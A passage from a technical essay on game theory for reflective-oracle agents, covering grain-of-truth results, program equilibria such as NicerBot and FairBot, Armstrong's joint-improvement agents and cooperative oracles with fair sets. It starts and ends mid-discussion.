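The proof pairs each deterministic strategy with an "evil twin", an opposing strategy that makes it perform badly. In Matching Pennies, any best response to a strategy is its evil twin. Diversity guarantees that the twin is in the set, and learnability means that the player would learn to predict it. The player would then see that it should change its own strategy, so the original strategy can't have been optimal. Randomising doesn't avoid the problem, because a randomising strategy can be optimal only if the deterministic strategies it mixes are optimal too.

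If the players are impatient enough, the theorem covers games in which neither player has an action that is at least as good as every other whatever the opponent does. For some of these games, including Matching Pennies, it holds at any level of patience. The theorem doesn't cover the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is always best within a single round, so we can learn little about the general problem from that game's easy solutions.

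### A class that contains its own best responses

To one player, the game and the other players form a single environment that receives the player's actions and returns observations and rewards. Leike and colleagues consider the class of all environments that an oracle machine can simulate with one fixed reflective oracle. A machine that sometimes runs forever leaves some probability unassigned. The oracle still answers queries about that machine, and its answers supply the missing probability, so every machine yields a complete environment.

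The machines can be numbered, so a prior can give every environment positive probability. One standard prior gives each machine weight 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest program that describes it. The player predicts by averaging over all the environments, weighted by how well each has fitted the player's experience so far. Such an average is usually harder to compute than any of the environments in it, so a Bayesian player must be more powerful than whatever it is learning about. With the reflective oracle, however, the average is itself an environment in the class.

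The player can also compute its best response with the oracle. It compares two actions with the same single query that the one-shot agent uses, but replaces immediate utility with long-run value. An action's long-run value is the discounted reward the player expects if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards.

Together these steps prove Corollary 24 in Leike and colleagues, which states that for every lower semicomputable prior over the class, the Bayes-optimal policy is computable with the reflective oracle. A prior is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate its weights from below. An environment that contains other Bayesian players of this kind is therefore also in the class, so each player has a grain of truth about the others.

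This doesn't contradict Nachbar's theorem, because the class fails his diversity condition. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* gives the example of a player who, in round t, asks the oracle what machine number t would do and does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the class has some number, say 50, and in round 50 this player is certain to act differently. So no deterministic strategy in the class takes only actions that this player might take. A Bayes-optimal player could break every tie deterministically, but the resulting strategy is typically not in the class.

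Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different obstacle in 2001. If small random amounts are added to the payoffs in Matching Pennies, rational players will almost never be exactly indifferent between heads and tails, so they won't randomise and can't learn to predict each other. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* answers that the class contains only countably many strategies and doesn't allow payoffs to vary by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also make the two actions exactly equal in value by adjusting the players' beliefs through its answers about machines that never finish. This removes the contradiction but depends on a very finely tuned oracle.

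### When the players know the game

In the simplest case, the players know both the game and each other's strategies. Leike and colleagues prove (Theorem 25) that any multi-agent environment computable with the reflective oracle has policies, also computable with the oracle, that are each optimal given all the others. These policies form a subgame perfect Nash equilibrium, meaning they are best responses even after histories that never occur.

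Kalai and Lehrer studied players who know the game but not each other's strategies. The 2016 paper claimed that their result applied to the new class, but didn't prove that the result's conditions were met. It also said that every player must know that the others are Bayesian. Leike and Taylor, with Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, supply the proof and drop this requirement in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

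The proof constructs a strategy, ζ, to represent a player's uncertainty about an opponent. For every strategy π in the class, there is a constant c > 0 such that ζ gives any sequence of actions at least c times the probability that π gives it. A player that models its opponent as ζ can therefore learn to predict any opponent in the class. To keep its probabilities consistent, the program for ζ needs the probability it has given to the history so far. It gets this by querying the oracle about itself, so it never has to run itself.

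Theorem 21 covers computable infinitely repeated games in which every player models each opponent as ζ and plays a best response. It shows that for every ε > 0, there is almost surely a time after which the players' behaviour is within ε of some ε-Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which no player can gain more than ε by changing its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, very impatient players choose heads or tails with nearly equal probability, although the definition of a Bayesian player doesn't require it to randomise.

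### When the game is unknown

A Bayesian player that doesn't know the game can fail to learn, even with a grain of truth in its prior. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with Matching Pennies between two players who don't know the game. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third, though either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern.

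Both players can nevertheless be Bayes-optimal. Each has a "dogmatic" prior, which gives a very high probability to environments where any departure from its routine means zero reward forever. As long as the routine earns some reward, experimenting looks too risky, so the player never gets the evidence that would correct its belief. If the second player knew the game, it would know that tossing a coin wins half the rounds on average against any opponent, and it would not keep to a routine that wins only a third.

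Thompson sampling avoids this trap by making the player explore. The player draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were the true one until only a small fraction of its discounted future reward remains, then draws again. With δ = 0.9, the remaining discount weight falls below 1 per cent after 44 rounds. The threshold for redrawing shrinks over time, so the player follows each draw for longer. The player sometimes acts on a hypothesis it thinks unlikely, and so tests possibilities that a Bayes-optimal player would avoid.

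Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean: its expected shortfall from the optimal value tends to 0 in every environment in the class. Theorem 28 in the 2016 paper applies to players whose policies have this property and are computable with the reflective oracle. In any multi-agent environment computable with the oracle, the probability that a given player's policy is an ε-best response tends to 1 over time, for every ε > 0. The players don't need to know the game, or even that other players exist. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the proofs of the multi-agent results.

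The 2025 paper gives more careful conditions for a Thompson sampling player to be computable with the oracle. The prior's weights must sum to exactly 1, and a program with the oracle must be able to approximate them to any chosen precision. If the weights sum to less than 1, the player may try to draw an environment and never get one.

The equilibrium these players approach is weaker than the one in Theorem 25. They learn what happens along the path they follow, but they may remain wrong about how others would respond to moves that nobody makes. Leike and colleagues regard this as unavoidable, because a player can't learn about parts of an unknown environment that it never visits.

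### What limit computability adds

If the oracle is the limit computable one described earlier, the Thompson sampling strategies are limit computable too. Both papers therefore conclude that some limit computable strategies reach ε-best responses, in the sense of Theorem 28, in every computable multi-player game. A program can calculate better and better approximations to what such a player would do, without using an oracle.

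This is weaker than being able to run the player, because nobody can tell when the approximations have settled. A real agent has to move eventually, so it would be acting on an answer that might still change. The convergence theorems concern the exact strategies, so they don't show how well agents would do with provisional answers.

The theorems also assume that everyone uses the same oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* says this is hard to justify as a description of people, but speculates that it might be reasonable for people who share a culture.

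### Many equilibria, some of them unfair

Convergence to Nash play doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach, and the repeated dilemma has many. With δ = 0.9, the players can repeat a three-round cycle in which both cooperate twice, and then the first defects while the second cooperates. Any departure from the cycle leads to permanent defection. The first player averages 4/3 per round and the second 1/3, but this is still a Nash equilibrium, because the second player would get less by deviating.

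The players can also cooperate in every round or defect in every round, so agents that predict accurately and best-respond can reach good, bad or unfair outcomes. The cooperative equilibria all depend on later rounds, because a player can then lose future payoffs by defecting. When δ is 0, future payoffs don't matter, and defecting is the best response in every round. Future payoffs don't matter to two agents who meet only once either, so they still both defect, as the theorem for one-shot games implies.

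## The case for changing the agents' rule: matching the other's predicted cooperation

A reflective oracle only reports probabilities, which programs can use in different ways. The equilibrium theorems apply to agents that take the best action given those probabilities. For example, two agents that instead match each other's predicted probability of cooperating can cooperate fully in a single round, though with some oracles they defect. A better rule would make cooperation the only consistent prediction, without losing much against an opponent who defects.

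### NicerBot

Jessica Taylor, one of the three researchers who introduced reflective oracles, proposed such a rule and called it NicerBot. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε. The rest of the time it cooperates with the probability that the oracle gives for the opponent's cooperation. When two NicerBots meet, their probabilities of cooperating must satisfy

p = ε + (1 − ε)q

q = ε + (1 − ε)p

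The equations are easier to solve for the probabilities of defecting, 1 − p and 1 − q:

1 − p = (1 − ε)(1 − q)

1 − q = (1 − ε)(1 − p)

Putting the second equation into the first gives 1 − p = (1 − ε)²(1 − p). Since (1 − ε)² is less than 1, 1 − p must be 0. Both players therefore cooperate with certainty, and each gets 1.

Suppose ε = 0.01 and the oracle predicted that each player would cooperate with probability 0.37. Each would then cooperate with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.37 = 0.3763, so the prediction would be false. A prediction of mutual defection would also be false, because each player would still cooperate with probability 0.01. Every reflective oracle has to predict full cooperation here, so nobody needs to select a good oracle. The same is true if one player is a NicerBot and the other is a plain matching agent, because then q = p and the first equation again gives p = 1.

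Against a constant defector, q is 0 and NicerBot cooperates with probability ε. NicerBot's payoff is then −ε and the defector's is 2ε, while both would get 0 if NicerBot always defected. A best responder also gets 2ε against NicerBot, since it always defects in this game. NicerBot thus risks losing ε against defectors to gain 1 against another NicerBot.

The rule depends on someone knowing which action is cooperative. If the agents instead defect with probability ε and otherwise match, the equations are the same with the two actions exchanged, and mutual defection is the only fixed point.

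### Running the opponent instead of asking an oracle

Without an oracle, two programs that try to match by running each other's code loop forever, as described earlier. A reflective oracle would remove the loop, but according to *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), whether copying then works depends on the oracle, as it does for matching agents.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves both problems with a program that needs no oracle. This program, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates immediately with probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program against the FairBot and copies the opponent's move. Two of these programs still call each other, but each call has probability ε of cooperating immediately and ending the chain. Every earlier call then copies that move, so both programs always cooperate.

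The chain contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, which is 99 when ε is 0.01. With a smaller ε, the agent loses less to a defector but takes longer to run. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a good compiler could recognise the pattern and skip most of the calls. NicerBot, by contrast, needs at most two oracle queries on average, however small ε is.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat in a repeated game. In the one-shot version, the outright cooperation corresponds to the first round and each simulation to a later one. He also generalises the method to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single round.

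Oesterheld's result concerns a program game, in which the players choose programs that can read each other's code and the programs then choose the moves. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game. To see why two ε-grounded FairBots form one, suppose that somebody submits a program against a FairBot and that this program cooperates with probability p. The FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. With the payoffs used here, the other player gets

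2(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p = 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p

This increases with p if ε is below 1/2, so the best program to submit cooperates with certainty. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of 2/3 because it uses different payoffs (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, if only one player defects, 4 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator).

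The same calculation works for NicerBot if the oracle is accurate about whichever program the opponent submits. A player who switches to a defecting program also changes what NicerBot predicts, and so loses NicerBot's cooperation. The one-shot theorem holds the other's behaviour fixed, so a player facing certain cooperation would gain by defecting. People accept both calculations but disagree about which one a rational agent should act on.

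With more than two players, simulation may never finish. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that a program which simulates two opponents with probability 1 − ε each starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. With ε = 0.01 that is 1.98, so the simulations multiply. In their fix, each program draws a random limit on simulation depth and controls the random numbers its simulations receive so that the simulated programs have lower limits.

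An oracle avoids the multiplying simulations. Suppose each of several players cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise picks another player at random and matches it. Let d be the highest probability with which any player defects. Each player defects with probability at most (1 − ε)d, so d is at most (1 − ε)d and must be 0.

Picking one opponent at random doesn't work in every game, though. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player game in which player 1 has to punish whichever of the others defects. If player 1 simulates player 2 and finds a defection, it can't tell whether player 2 is the original defector or is punishing player 3.

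### Compatibility with other cooperative programs

The oldest cooperative program in this literature cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies form an equilibrium, but an extra space in one of them makes both defect. NicerBot and the ε-grounded FairBot avoid this because they respond to what the opponent does, not to how its code is written. But two programmers might also choose quite different methods of cooperating, and it isn't obvious that these would work together.

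Oesterheld examines this in his 2022 note. Besides his own FairBot, he considers three programs that look for mathematical proofs about the opponent:

- DUPOC ("defect unless proof of opponent cooperation") cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it.
- CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent") needs to prove only that the opponent will cooperate if it does.
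- PrudentBot requires the same proof as DUPOC, and also a proof that the opponent defects against a constant defector with at least some probability θ.

He finds that any two of these four programs cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium, as long as ε is between 0 and 2/3 and θ is at most 1 − ε. None of them cooperates with the program that accepts only exact copies.

The proof for DUPOC and the ε-grounded FairBot uses Löb's theorem from logic. Under this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with DUPOC. If P is provable, DUPOC finds the proof and cooperates. FairBot either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC, so it cooperates too, which makes P true. The formal system can prove this implication from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P, and both programs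 cooperate.

Strictly speaking, DUPOC is not a program, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a proof exists. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that two copies still cooperate if each searches only for proofs up to a sufficiently large length.

The condition on θ is needed because the ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with a constant defector. With ε = 0.01, it defects against a constant defector with probability 0.99, which is enough for a PrudentBot that requires 0.95. A PrudentBot that required certainty would defect against FairBot, and FairBot would then cooperate with it with probability only 0.01.

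Oesterheld attributes the compatibility to the similarity between playing against his FairBot and playing against a copy of oneself. Playing against NicerBot is similar too, but Oesterheld's proofs cover ordinary programs. An opponent that searches for proofs would also need to know that the oracle is reflective to reason about NicerBot.

### Opponents that cooperate whatever happens

If the opponent always cooperates, NicerBot does too, and gets 1 when it could have had 2 by defecting. Filan regards this as a serious weakness of the ε-grounded FairBot, because most things that an agent meets, such as a rock with "cooperate" written on it, are not strategic and give it no reason to cooperate.

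Oesterheld replies that whether to exploit an unconditional cooperator depends on where it came from. Suppose its programmer picked it at random from a list in which the first program always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with the first, and so on. A program that defects against the first then loses the cooperation of the second. Oesterheld would take the possibility of such a list seriously against a programmer who knows this literature, but in a tournament full of careless entries he would mostly try to exploit unconditional cooperators.

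Ideally, a program would determine whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. In a repeated game, it can test this by defecting once. In a single round, it has to reason about an action it may not take. PrudentBot's extra test, which checks how the opponent treats a constant defector, is only a substitute for this reasoning, because the opponent may treat PrudentBot differently.

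The online essay *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* lists three problems with NicerBot: it is not a best response to itself, it has no obvious counterpart to PrudentBot, and it doesn't look like what a general decision theory would produce. The essay describes NicerBot as cooperating with a probability ε higher than it predicts for the opponent, which differs slightly from Taylor's rule. Against this version, an opponent can cooperate with probability 1 − ε and still get full cooperation in return, for a payoff of 1 + ε. So this version is not a best response to itself even when the players are choosing programs. Taylor's version is a best response to itself if ε is small, because an opponent that cooperates less loses more than it gains. The other two problems apply to both versions.

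The essay's alternative gives each player a more detailed prediction, a string of letters. The first letter is a sample of the opponent's move, C or D. The second is the opponent's prediction of the player's move, the third is the opponent's prediction of the player's prediction, and so on. To generate these strings, one player chosen at random moves without any prediction, the other moves after seeing that move, and the process continues forever. The long-run frequencies give the probabilities on which the players finally act.

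A FairBot in this setting cooperates if its prediction is empty and otherwise copies the prediction's first letter. It cooperates fully with itself and never cooperates more often than its opponent, so it avoids NicerBot's loss of ε. Cooperating on an empty prediction still steers two FairBots towards cooperation, even though an empty prediction has probability 0 in the final game. The essay also constructs a PrudentBot, which reads further along the string and, roughly, defects if the opponent will cooperate even when expecting defection. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and exploits a program that always cooperates.

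A commenter on the essay doubts that real agents could rely on such predictions, because they would have to make the predictions themselves. An opponent might also behave like FairBot on every finite string and defect on infinite ones. To rule this out, agents would need proofs about the opponent's code, and if they can find such proofs, they could use them to cooperate directly.

### Armstrong's rule of joint improvement

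Taylor proposed NicerBot in reply to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, whose proposed agents use the payoffs instead of a label that marks one action as cooperative. Armstrong called the simplest one LP, for "locally Pareto". LP queries the oracle for its own strategy and the other player's, to within a small margin of error. It then checks whether some small change to both strategies would raise both payoffs. If not, LP plays the strategy that the oracle predicted for it. If so, LP plays the predicted strategy with probability 1 − ε and its own part of the change with probability ε.

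In the prisoner's dilemma, a joint improvement exists whenever p and q are both below 1. LP then cooperates with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε

which is higher than p, so the oracle's prediction of p was wrong. The prediction can be right only if no joint improvement remains, which means that p = 1 or q = 1, apart from a small error due to the margin. LP therefore always reaches a Pareto optimal outcome, whoever the opponent is.

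This doesn't make it a good outcome for LP. If the opponent always defects, q is 0, and the only Pareto optimal outcome left has p = 1. LP cooperates with certainty and gets −1, while the defector gets 2. The fault in the rule is that LP carries out its own half of a joint improvement without checking that the other player will carry out the other half. Two LPs can also end up with one of them cooperating and the other defecting, since that outcome is Pareto optimal too. (A NicerBot that meets an LP is safer, because NicerBot's equation and the condition p = 1 or q = 1 are both satisfied only by full cooperation.)

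Armstrong's next agent, neLP, adds a test to prevent exploitation. It calculates the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. In this game, it can guarantee 0 by defecting. If the predicted outcome would give it clearly less than this guaranteed payoff, it plays the strategy that secures it. Otherwise it follows LP's rule.

Against a constant defector, neLP's payoff is −p. If the oracle predicted any noticeable amount of cooperation, that payoff would be noticeably below 0, so neLP would defect and make the prediction false. The only consistent p is therefore so close to 0 that neLP can't distinguish its payoff from the minimum.

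Two neLPs still reach a Pareto optimal outcome. The minimum test can't apply to either player at a fixed point, because that player would then defect, and a player who defects can't have a negative payoff. LP's rule then excludes every outcome that could be improved for both players. In the outcomes that remain, one player cooperates with certainty and the other with probability at least 1/2. The payoffs range from 0 and 1.5, through 1 each, to 1.5 and 0.

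### Allowed regions and greedy players

A player might want more than its guaranteed minimum, so Armstrong considers raising the minimum in neLP's test. For example, a player might defect whenever its predicted payoff is below 0.5. This works against LP or a constant cooperator, but when two such players meet, mutual defection becomes a consistent prediction, because it gives both a predicted payoff of 0 and so makes both defect. Full cooperation is also consistent, so the outcome depends on the oracle.

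Armstrong's solution is to replace the minimum with an allowed region of outcomes for each player. A player defects if the predicted outcome is clearly outside its region, and otherwise looks for joint improvements. These regions resemble the fair sets of later work on cooperative oracles. For example, suppose each player accepts an outcome if its own payoff is at least half of the other's. No outcome in this game is outside both players' regions, so the players can't both reject a prediction and settle on mutual defection. One of them ends up cooperating with certainty and the other with probability at least 0.8. The player with the lower payoff gets between 0.6 and 1.

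Suppose the first player demands at least 1.5 times the other's payoff, while the second still accepts half of the first's. Their regions overlap, so they can still cooperate. The second player cooperates with certainty, and the first cooperates with a probability between 0.8 and 0.875. The first player then gets between 1.125 and 1.2, and the second gets between 0.6 and 0.75.

If both players are greedy, their demands conflict, because they can't both get 1.5 times the other's payoff unless both payoffs are 0. Any prediction that both will cooperate is therefore unacceptable to at least one of them, who responds by defecting. For instance, if the oracle predicted that both would cooperate with probability 0.3, each would get 0.3 but demand 0.45, and both would defect. The only consistent prediction is mutual defection, within the margin of error. A player with a greedier region does better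 against accommodating opponents but gets nothing against equally greedy ones.

NicerBot is close to a player that demands exactly as much as the other gets. With these payoffs, U1 is at least U2 when q is at least p, so if the first player makes this demand, it accepts any outcome in which the other cooperates at least as often as it does. Two such players must both cooperate fully. Against a constant cooperator, such a player differs from NicerBot because any p is Pareto optimal and acceptable to it, so the oracle decides how much it cooperates.

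In some other games, players who randomise independently cannot achieve the best average payoffs, so these agents reach only the best outcomes available without shared randomness.

### A stag hunt

LP searches only for small improvements, which is enough in the prisoner's dilemma but not in Armstrong's stag hunt. In the stag hunt, two players each choose to hunt stag or hare. A player can catch a hare alone for a payoff of 3, but catching a stag takes both players and gives each a payoff of 4.

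| First player | Second player | U1 | U2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | 4 | 4 |
| Stag | Hare | 0 | 3 |
| Hare | Stag | 3 | 0 |
| Hare | Hare | 3 | 3 |

Let p and q now be the probabilities of hunting stag. The payoffs are

U1 = 4pq + 3(1 − p)

U2 = 4pq + 3(1 − q)

If both players hunt hare, p and q are 0. A player who slightly raises their probability of hunting stag loses 3 per unit of probability, and the other gains nothing, because a hare is worth 3 whatever the other player does. If both raise their probability by the same small amount, both lose. So LP finds no joint improvement and can stay at (Hare, Hare), although (Stag, Stag) would be better for both.

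Small joint steps towards stag raise both players' payoffs only if they already hunt it often enough. If both hunt stag with probability x, each gets 4x² + 3(1 − x), which rises with x only when x is above 3/8. Below that, both gain by hunting hare more often, so LP would move back towards (Hare, Hare). If only one player hunts stag, it must do so with probability above 3/4 before the other gains by joining in. Both thresholds are cases of the condition p + q > 3/4, where p and q are the two players' probabilities of hunting stag.

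Armstrong therefore considers an agent, P, that raises its probability of hunting stag, even at a loss, until that probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 3/8, two copies of P reach (Stag, Stag). They don't play the worse mixtures on the way, because P's rule only makes the oracle's predictions of those mixtures false. To get an LP to move away from (Hare, Hare), P has to be willing to raise its probability to 3/4 on its own.

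Against an opponent who always hunts hare, P can end up hunting stag three times out of four. Its average payoff is then 0.75, instead of the 3 it would get by always hunting hare. Even with a threshold of 3/8, P gets at most 1.875. The opponent gets 3 whatever P does, so P's loss benefits nobody.

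## The case for choosing a better consistent prediction: fair sets and Pareto-optimal fixed points

NicerBot changes the agents' behaviour so that no accurate oracle can predict defection between them. Another approach is to leave several accurate predictions possible and choose an oracle that makes a good one, so that even plain matching agents cooperate fully.

Scott Garrabrant proposed this in 2017, together with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, in a series of online essays called *Cooperative Oracles*. The group had been looking for an improvement on NicerBot: an agent that cooperates with itself whichever reflective oracle it uses, but never loses even ε to a defector. Their proposal gives up the first of these aims. Each player rules out the outcomes in which it considers itself exploited, and the oracle picks a Pareto optimal outcome from those that remain. (Garrabrant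 planned five essays, but later wrote that he did not intend to go back to the subject.)

### Fair sets

An outcome r specifies a mixed strategy for every player, and ri is player i's part of it. In the prisoner's dilemma, r is the pair (p, q). Player i's fair set, Fi, contains the outcomes in which player i does not regard itself as exploited. The name "fair" is slightly misleading, since the set may include outcomes in which player i exploits others.

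A set of outcomes Fi qualifies as a fair set for player i only if there is a Kakutani map fi from outcomes to sets of player i's strategies such that r is in Fi exactly when ri is in fi(r). A Kakutani map has a closed graph and assigns each outcome a non-empty, convex set of responses. Fi therefore contains the outcomes at which player i's strategy is one of the responses that fi permits at that outcome.

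So whatever the others do, a player must have at least one strategy it regards as fair. With the others' strategies fixed, fi is a Kakutani map on player i's strategies alone, so it has a fixed point. For example, the first player in the dilemma can't accept only outcomes with q = 1, because it would have no acceptable response to a defector, so it can refuse to be exploited only through its own behaviour.

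A fair set must also vary continuously with what the others do. Suppose a player wants to defect if q is below 1/2 and cooperate otherwise. Its response jumps at 1/2, so these choices form a valid fair set only if the player also accepts every value of p when q is exactly 1/2. A program has this fair set if it queries the oracle about whether the other player is more likely than not to cooperate, then does what the oracle answers. When q is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random, so p can take any value between 0 and 1. *Cooperative Oracles* defends the continuity condition as what we should expect of agents that observe everyone's behaviour through something like a reflective oracle.

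### Why the players can always agree on something

Let F be the set of outcomes that are in every player's fair set. The procedure chooses an outcome that is Pareto optimal in F, so only other outcomes in F count as possible improvements. If several outcomes qualify, it chooses one arbitrarily. The procedure works only if F contains at least one outcome that is Pareto optimal in F.

The first part follows from Kakutani's theorem. The players' rules can be combined into one rule that assigns to each outcome r the set of outcomes in which every player i uses a strategy from fi(r). This combined rule is a Kakutani map on the set of all outcomes, so it has a non-empty, compact set of fixed points. An outcome r is a fixed point exactly when every ri is in fi(r), so this set is F.

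For the second part, let S1 be the set of outcomes in F that give player 1 its highest payoff. S1 is non-empty and compact because F is compact and the payoff is continuous. Let S2 be the set of outcomes in S1 that are best for player 2, and continue in this way up to Sn. Take any r in Sn, and suppose some outcome r′ in F is at least as good for everyone. Player 1 already gets its maximum at r, so it gets the same at r′, and r′ is in S1. Player 2 likewise gets its maximum over S1 at both outcomes, so r′ is in S2. The same argument applies to each remaining player, so nobody does better at r′, and r is Pareto optimal in F.

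The proof gives player 1 its favourite outcome and uses the other players' payoffs only to break ties. This shows that an optimum exists, but it is hardly a fair way to choose between several. The procedure also counts every player's payoff, so a spectator who wanted the others to do badly could make every outcome Pareto optimal (see the next section).

### Players who refuse to get less than the other

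In the first example in *Cooperative Oracles*, two players in the prisoner's dilemma each feel exploited if the other gets more. The payoffs are again U1 = 2q − p and U2 = 2p − q, so U1 is at least U2 when p ≤ q. The fair sets are therefore

F1: p ≤ q

F2: q ≤ p

A suitable rule for the first player is f1(p, q) = min(p, q), which leaves p unchanged exactly when p ≤ q. A program can follow this rule by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperating if it is below both p and q. It can check this digit by digit with the oracle. If the oracle predicted p = 0.5 and q = 0.3, the program would cooperate with probability 0.3, so the prediction for p would be false. If q is 0.8, any predicted p up to 0.8 comes true.

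Both conditions hold only when p = q. Each player's payoff is then this common value, so the unique Pareto optimum in F is p = q = 1. Against a constant defector, p must be 0 and the player loses nothing, whereas NicerBot would lose ε. But mutual defection is also a consistent prediction for two of these players, so, unlike two NicerBots, they need somebody to choose the right oracle.

A plain matching agent has a smaller fair set, because it also rejects outcomes in which it gets more than the other player. Against an unconditional cooperator, which accepts an outcome only if q = 1, a matching agent must cooperate too. The player with fair set p ≤ q accepts any p, so F contains every outcome with q = 1. This player gets 2 − p and the cooperator gets 2p − 1, so every change in p helps one and hurts the other. All these outcomes are therefore Pareto optimal, and the arbitrary choice between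 them determines the cooperator's payoff, which can be anywhere from −1 to 1.

A commenter suggested applying the players' ideas of fairness again, but only to the Pareto-optimal outcomes, and repeating this until nothing changes. The reply was that the existence proof doesn't work for this procedure. The original set of outcomes contains every combination of the players' strategies, so each player can rule out outcomes by changing its own strategy. This isn't true of the Pareto-optimal set, because a player that changes only its own strategy may produce an outcome outside the set.

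### Disagreeing about what is fair

*Cooperative Oracles* presents fair sets as a formal version of an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). Yudkowsky considers four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma between two agents that know each other's source code. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. The first agent offers to cooperate in three rounds if the second cooperates in all four, which would give the first 14 and the second 9. A best responder would accept, because 9 is more than 8. Yudkowsky thinks the second agent should refuse, because otherwise agents that know its code will never offer it anything better.

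But refusing every unfair offer hurts both agents when they honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose the first agent considers 12 each fair, while the second considers 11 for the first and 13 for itself fair. If both insist, they get 8 each. Yudkowsky suggests that they could settle on 10 for the first and 11 for the second. Each agent would then see both itself and the other get less than in the deal it considers fair, so neither would gain by claiming a larger share. His rule is to accept an unfair bargain only if it also leaves the other side worse off than a fair one would.

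Three years later, he applied the same idea to a simpler case, the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A best responder accepts any positive offer, because rejecting it would lose money. A proposer who predicts this offers almost nothing. A responder who rejects everything below half avoids this, but gets nothing from a proposer who thinks a fair offer is even slightly lower.

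Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, suggests rejecting low offers only some of the time. Take a pool of $100, and suppose that the responder considers $50 fair. It accepts any offer of at least $50 and rejects a lower offer of x dollars with probability

(50 − x) / (100 − x)

If the proposer suggests keeping $60 and giving $40, the responder rejects with probability 1/6. The proposer's expected payoff is 5/6 of $60, or $50, and the responder's is 5/6 of $40, or about $33.30. If the proposer tries to keep $90, the responder rejects with probability 4/9, and the proposer again gets $50 on average. So the proposer can't gain by offering less than $50, but the responder still gets something from a proposer who honestly disagrees about what is fair.

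If the responder accepts an offer of $x with probability 50/(100 − x), the proposer neither gains nor loses by making a low offer. Yudkowsky therefore raises this probability to the power 1.01. The responder then accepts $40 with probability just under 5/6, and the proposer expects about $49.90. Lower offers cost the proposer slightly more.

The proposal is costly, since one in six offers of $40 destroys the whole pool. Yudkowsky says he made it in response to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining method can both guarantee Pareto optimal results and give agents no reason to lie about their preferences. He wanted to remove the reason to lie while staying as close to Pareto optimality as possible.

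How steep the penalty should be depends on which other responders the proposer might meet. Suppose most responders accept an offer of $30 with probability 0.7, which gives the proposer $49 on average, but some softer ones accept with probability 0.9, which gives the proposer $63. If more than one responder in 14 is soft, the proposer expects more than $50 from offering $30, and the others would have to reject more often to bring that average down to $50 or less. Yudkowsky thinks this may help explain why people in experiments are harsher than his formula. In one set of results, they accepted 79 per cent of offers of two fifths of the money, but only 45 per cent of offers of three tenths.

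### Two greedy players in the dilemma

The second example in *Cooperative Oracles* brings graded refusals into the prisoner's dilemma. Each player now thinks that it should cooperate only 90 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates. With p = 0.9 and q = 1, the first player gets 1.1 and the second gets 0.8. The first player won't let the second get more than 0.8. It also wants the second to lose by deviating from this split, so for every unit by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1, it requires the second's payoff to be at least 0.1 below 0.8:

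0.8 − U2 ≥ 0.1(1.1 − U1)

Putting in the payoffs gives

0.8 − 2p + q ≥ 0.11 − 0.2q + 0.1p

0.69 + 1.2q ≥ 2.1p

p ≤ (23 + 40q) / 70

When q is 1, the limit on p is 63/70, or 0.9, as intended. The rule f1(p, q) = min(p, (23 + 40q)/70) has this fair set and always gives a valid probability. The second player's condition is the same with p and q swapped.

The outcomes that satisfy both conditions form a kite. Three of its corners are (0, 0), (23/70, 0) and (0, 23/70), and the fourth is where the two limits meet. There p = q and 70p = 23 + 40p, so p = q = 23/30. The payoffs are linear in p and q, so each player's highest payoff in the kite is at a corner. The first player gets 0, about −0.33, about 0.66 and about 0.77 at the four corners in that order. The fourth corner is therefore best for the first player and, by symmetry, for the second, so p = q = 23/30 is the unique Pareto optimum and gives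 each player about 0.77.

Full cooperation would give them 1 each, so each loses 0.23 through their greed. A greedy player that meets one with the fair set q ≤ p also ends up at 23/30, but would have got 1 by asking only for equality. Greedy players in Armstrong's scheme do much worse, because each demands a fixed multiple of the other's payoff, so they end up defecting. Here the demands become milder as cooperation falls. The first player insists on cooperating 0.1 less than the other when q is 1, but asks for no advantage when q is 23/30.

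The results depend on the choice of 0.1 as the penalty. With a penalty of k per unit, the two greedy players each get (0.8 − 1.1k)/(1 − k). The last column of the table shows the most a constant defector could get from one of them.

| Penalty k | Payoff to each of two greedy players | Most a constant defector could get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

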